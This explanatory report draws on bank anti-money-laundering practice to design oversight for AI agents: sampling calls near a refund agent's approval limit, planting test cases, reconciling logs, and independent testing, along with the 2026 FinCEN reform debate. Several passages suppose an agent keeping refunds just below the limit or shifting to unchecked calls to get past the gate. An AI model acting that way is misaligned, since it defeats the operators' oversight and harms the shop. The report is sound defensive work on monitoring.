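When harm is rare, it matters a great deal which calls a reviewer samples. Suppose a gate allows 40,000 calls a day and eight of them are harmful. A random sample of 400 has about an 8% chance of including any of the eight. Now suppose six of the eight are refunds of $180 to $200, just under the shop's approval limit, and only 800 of the allowed calls fall in that range. A random sample of 400 from those 800 has a 98% chance of including at least one of the six. Some of the sample should still be drawn at random from all allowed calls, because a reviewer who looked only near the limit would never see an agent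 that stays well below it.

Planted test cases can measure the share of bad calls that a gate stops, which ordinary records can't, because the tester knows how many were planted. Anthropic's test of approval requests is good evidence for the method, because the planted commands exposed carelessness that the high approval rate for real requests could not prove. A small number of cases gives only a rough figure. If a gate stops 47 of 50 planted calls, its true rate for calls of that kind could be between about 83% and 99%. The rate for attacks that the tester didn't think of may be much lower.

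Reconciliation means comparing two records that ought to agree. At Starling Bank, breaches of the ban on new high-risk accounts fell sharply after the bank introduced daily automated checks. This is the clearest before-and-after evidence for any of these practices, although Starling was under regulatory pressure at the time and may have improved in other ways. Commonwealth Bank's case shows the risk of not reconciling, since a simple count of large deposits would have exposed its missing cash reports.

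There have to be enough reviewers for the number of cases. US Bancorp capped its alerts and, as a result, failed to file reports it should have filed. An agent can overwhelm reviewers much faster than bank customers do. If a gate refers 1% of an agent's 43,200 daily calls to a person and each review takes five minutes, that agent needs four or five full-time reviewers. Anthropic's testers also became less careful as requests piled up, so a longer queue may make decisions worse as well as slower.

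A bank in this position is tempted to raise its thresholds. A gate's operator can make the agent wait instead, because the action has not happened yet. Managers will see the delay and want to fix it, whereas the alerts a bank loses by raising its thresholds are easy to overlook.

Independent testing has a mixed record. The Hong Kong regulator rebuilt monitoring scenarios itself and could confirm that most worked as specified, but Community Federal's internal auditor missed weaknesses in the bank's programme. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposal to reform US requirements, treats a bank's own staff as independent if they take no part in the work they test, but generally not if they report to the officer in charge of the programme. An outside consultant who helped to develop the bank's controls would not count as independent either.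 By the same standard, an AI model that drafted a gate's rules would not be an independent tester of them.

The evidence for giving each rule an owner and an expiry date is only indirect. Aparício and colleagues found redundant fraud rules, and Wool found insecure firewall rules, which suggests that regular reviews would find many rules to remove. Automatic expiry would be dangerous for a rule that prevents serious harm, since the protection could lapse while the rule's owner was away. Automatic expiry is safer for permissions and exceptions, where a lapse only causes extra refusals.

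For the shop's refund agent, these practices might look like this:

| Banking practice | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Sampling what the rules allowed | Each week, an employee checks 100 random refunds and 100 just below the $200 approval limit |
| Planting test cases | A tester tries forbidden refunds in a copy of the system, and adds a few to the real approval queue with payment switched off |
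| Reconciling data feeds | Every night, a program compares the payment service's own list of refunds with the gate's log and reports any that appear in only one |
| Matching reviewers to alerts | When 20 refunds are waiting for approval, the agent cannot propose more |
| Independent testing | Someone who did not write the rules tests them, and the agent cannot edit the rules, the tests or the log |
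| Owner and expiry date | An employee is responsible for each rule; exceptions lapse after six months, while bans stay in force until the employee reviews them |

The nightly comparison is probably the best place to start. It takes little effort and can find refunds that are missing from the gate's log. A missing refund means that some route bypasses the gate, which better rules would not fix.

### Pooling data across institutions

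Banks in several countries have tried to overcome their narrow view of each customer by sharing data. In 2020 five Dutch banks, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to search their combined business payments for suspicious patterns. The banks replaced identifying details with pseudonyms before sending the data, and each investigated the alerts on its own customers.

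From the start, the Dutch banks in the scheme needed new legislation to pool their monitoring fully, and the country's data protection authority objected that this would amount to mass surveillance. In 2024 the EU adopted a regulation, which applies from July 2027, that restricts this kind of sharing mainly to customers who show signs of higher risk. The scheme was meant to find patterns among customers who did not yet look risky, so the banks scaled it back.

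Singapore chose a narrower design. Its central bank launched the COSMIC platform with six large banks in April 2024, initially to cover the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank may share information about a customer only when the customer's behaviour shows defined warning signs. This protects most customers' privacy, but it can't reveal a launderer whose activity looks ordinary at every bank.

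Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act shields US banks from liability when they voluntarily share information. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes guidance FinCEN issued in June, which confirms that the protection covers suspected fraud, including attempts, and that a bank need not identify specific criminal proceeds before sharing.

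Project Hertha's simulation is still the clearest measurement of what a wider view adds. The gain was modest, and the simulation does not show how much of it would remain under the legal limits in the Netherlands or Singapore.

An operator can monitor its own agent without pooling data with others, but pooling would help against attackers who move from one operator to the next. Operators could share the text of planted instructions, the accounts that attackers tried to pay and the sequences of calls that got past a gate. This would resemble COSMIC more than the Dutch scheme, because the operators would share warnings and keep most of their logs private. A company that supplies the same model to many operators may already be able to see an attack spread, if its contracts and privacy law allow it to look. But sharing rules also carries a risk, because if many operators copy the same gate, an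 attacker who finds a way past one can use it on all of them.

### Would the US reform judge banks by results?

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new requirements for the anti-money-laundering programmes of banks and ten other kinds of financial business, including casinos and insurers. A summary by FinCEN (2026) gives the aim as effectiveness in combating illicit finance "rather than mere technical compliance". But the proposed definition of an effective programme is mostly about procedure. An institution would have to

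- establish the programme, which means designing controls to fit a documented assessment of its risks, arranging independent tests, training its staff and naming a responsible officer in the United States; and
- maintain it, which means carrying out that design "in all material respects".

In an earlier consultation, FinCEN considered defining an effective programme partly by whether it gave the authorities highly useful information. The 2026 definition does not include this test. FinCEN argues that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse.

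Results would matter later, when FinCEN's director decides whether to act against a bank or reviews another regulator's plan to do so. The director would consider how far the bank has provided useful information or produced "demonstrable outputs" from new analytical tools. Good results could therefore help a bank facing such action, but the proposal sets no minimum for how much laundering a bank must catch.

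The procedural test is fairly strict. FinCEN's examples of failed implementation include ignoring repeated warnings and running a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions. TD Bank's unmonitored payments would presumably count, and US Bancorp's staffing might too. A bank must also update its programme's design when its risks change significantly, such as when it launches a new product. If it doesn't, FinCEN may treat the programme as no longer properly established.

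That distinction matters because a bank with a properly established programme would gain new protection. Regulators could take major action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. Regulators acting on FinCEN's behalf would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice and consider its views. Examiners would be expected not to substitute their own "subjective judgment" for a bank's reasonable decisions about risk. These limits would not affect criminal liability.

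The proposal might also make old rules easier to retire. FinCEN says that responsible experiments with new technology would not by themselves raise a bank's risk of major action. Hill and Davidson (2026), who chair a House committee and one of its subcommittees, want the final rule to let institutions use AI throughout their programmes.

The consultation closed on 9 June. The accounting firm BDO (2026) reported in August that FinCEN had not announced a target date for a final rule, and that institutions would have roughly 12 months to comply after it was issued. In late October Morrison Foerster still described the plan as a proposal. The Federal Reserve published its own version in July. According to BDO, that version omits the duty to consult FinCEN, so banks under different regulators could face different procedures.

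The American Bankers Association strongly supports the plan's shift to risk-based compliance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA backs proposed overhaul of BSA program rule* (2026). State regulators, represented by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, also support judging design and implementation separately, but want consultation with FinCEN to be optional.

Critics mostly accept the aim and object to the threshold for enforcement. FDD's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a submission from a national security policy institute, argues that "significant or systemic failure" is poorly defined and suited to catching catastrophic breakdowns, while sanctioned states and drug cartels need only one gap at one bank. FDD also objects to the limits on examiners, who may notice a new method of evasion before any bank has written a rule for it.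 It supports a larger role for FinCEN but warns that the agency is understaffed, having reportedly lost 11% of its staff in a year.

FDD cites a Chinese network that allegedly moved $92 million through North Carolina branches of Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America between 2022 and 2024, and it describes the banks as otherwise compliant. But in October 2026 Bank of America admitted to willful failures in its programme throughout that period. The case is therefore weaker evidence than FDD supposed that launderers can beat a sound programme. The general argument still holds for AI gates, where a single unguarded tool can be enough to bypass the gate.

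Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, worries about programmes that look good on paper but fail in practice. FinCEN says it does not intend to permit "paper programs", but the group wants the rule to state that a failure can be significant even if it affects only one line of business, such as private banking. It also asks FinCEN to clarify that fewer alerts or reports do not by themselves prove that a programme is effective, because a bank can reduce them by making its monitoring less sensitive or cutting staff.

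Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported on 3 December that the Financial Action Task Force and two other international bodies had concluded that the US was falling short in combating money laundering. Supporters of the reform can cite this as a reason to change the system, and critics can cite it as a reason not to relax enforcement.

The group's point about falling alert numbers also applies to a gate. If refusals drop from 200 a week to 20, the agent may have learned to follow the policy, or it may have switched to calls the gate doesn't check. An operator can begin to tell these two cases apart by reviewing what the agent does in place of the refused calls and by checking whether the gate still stops planted violations.
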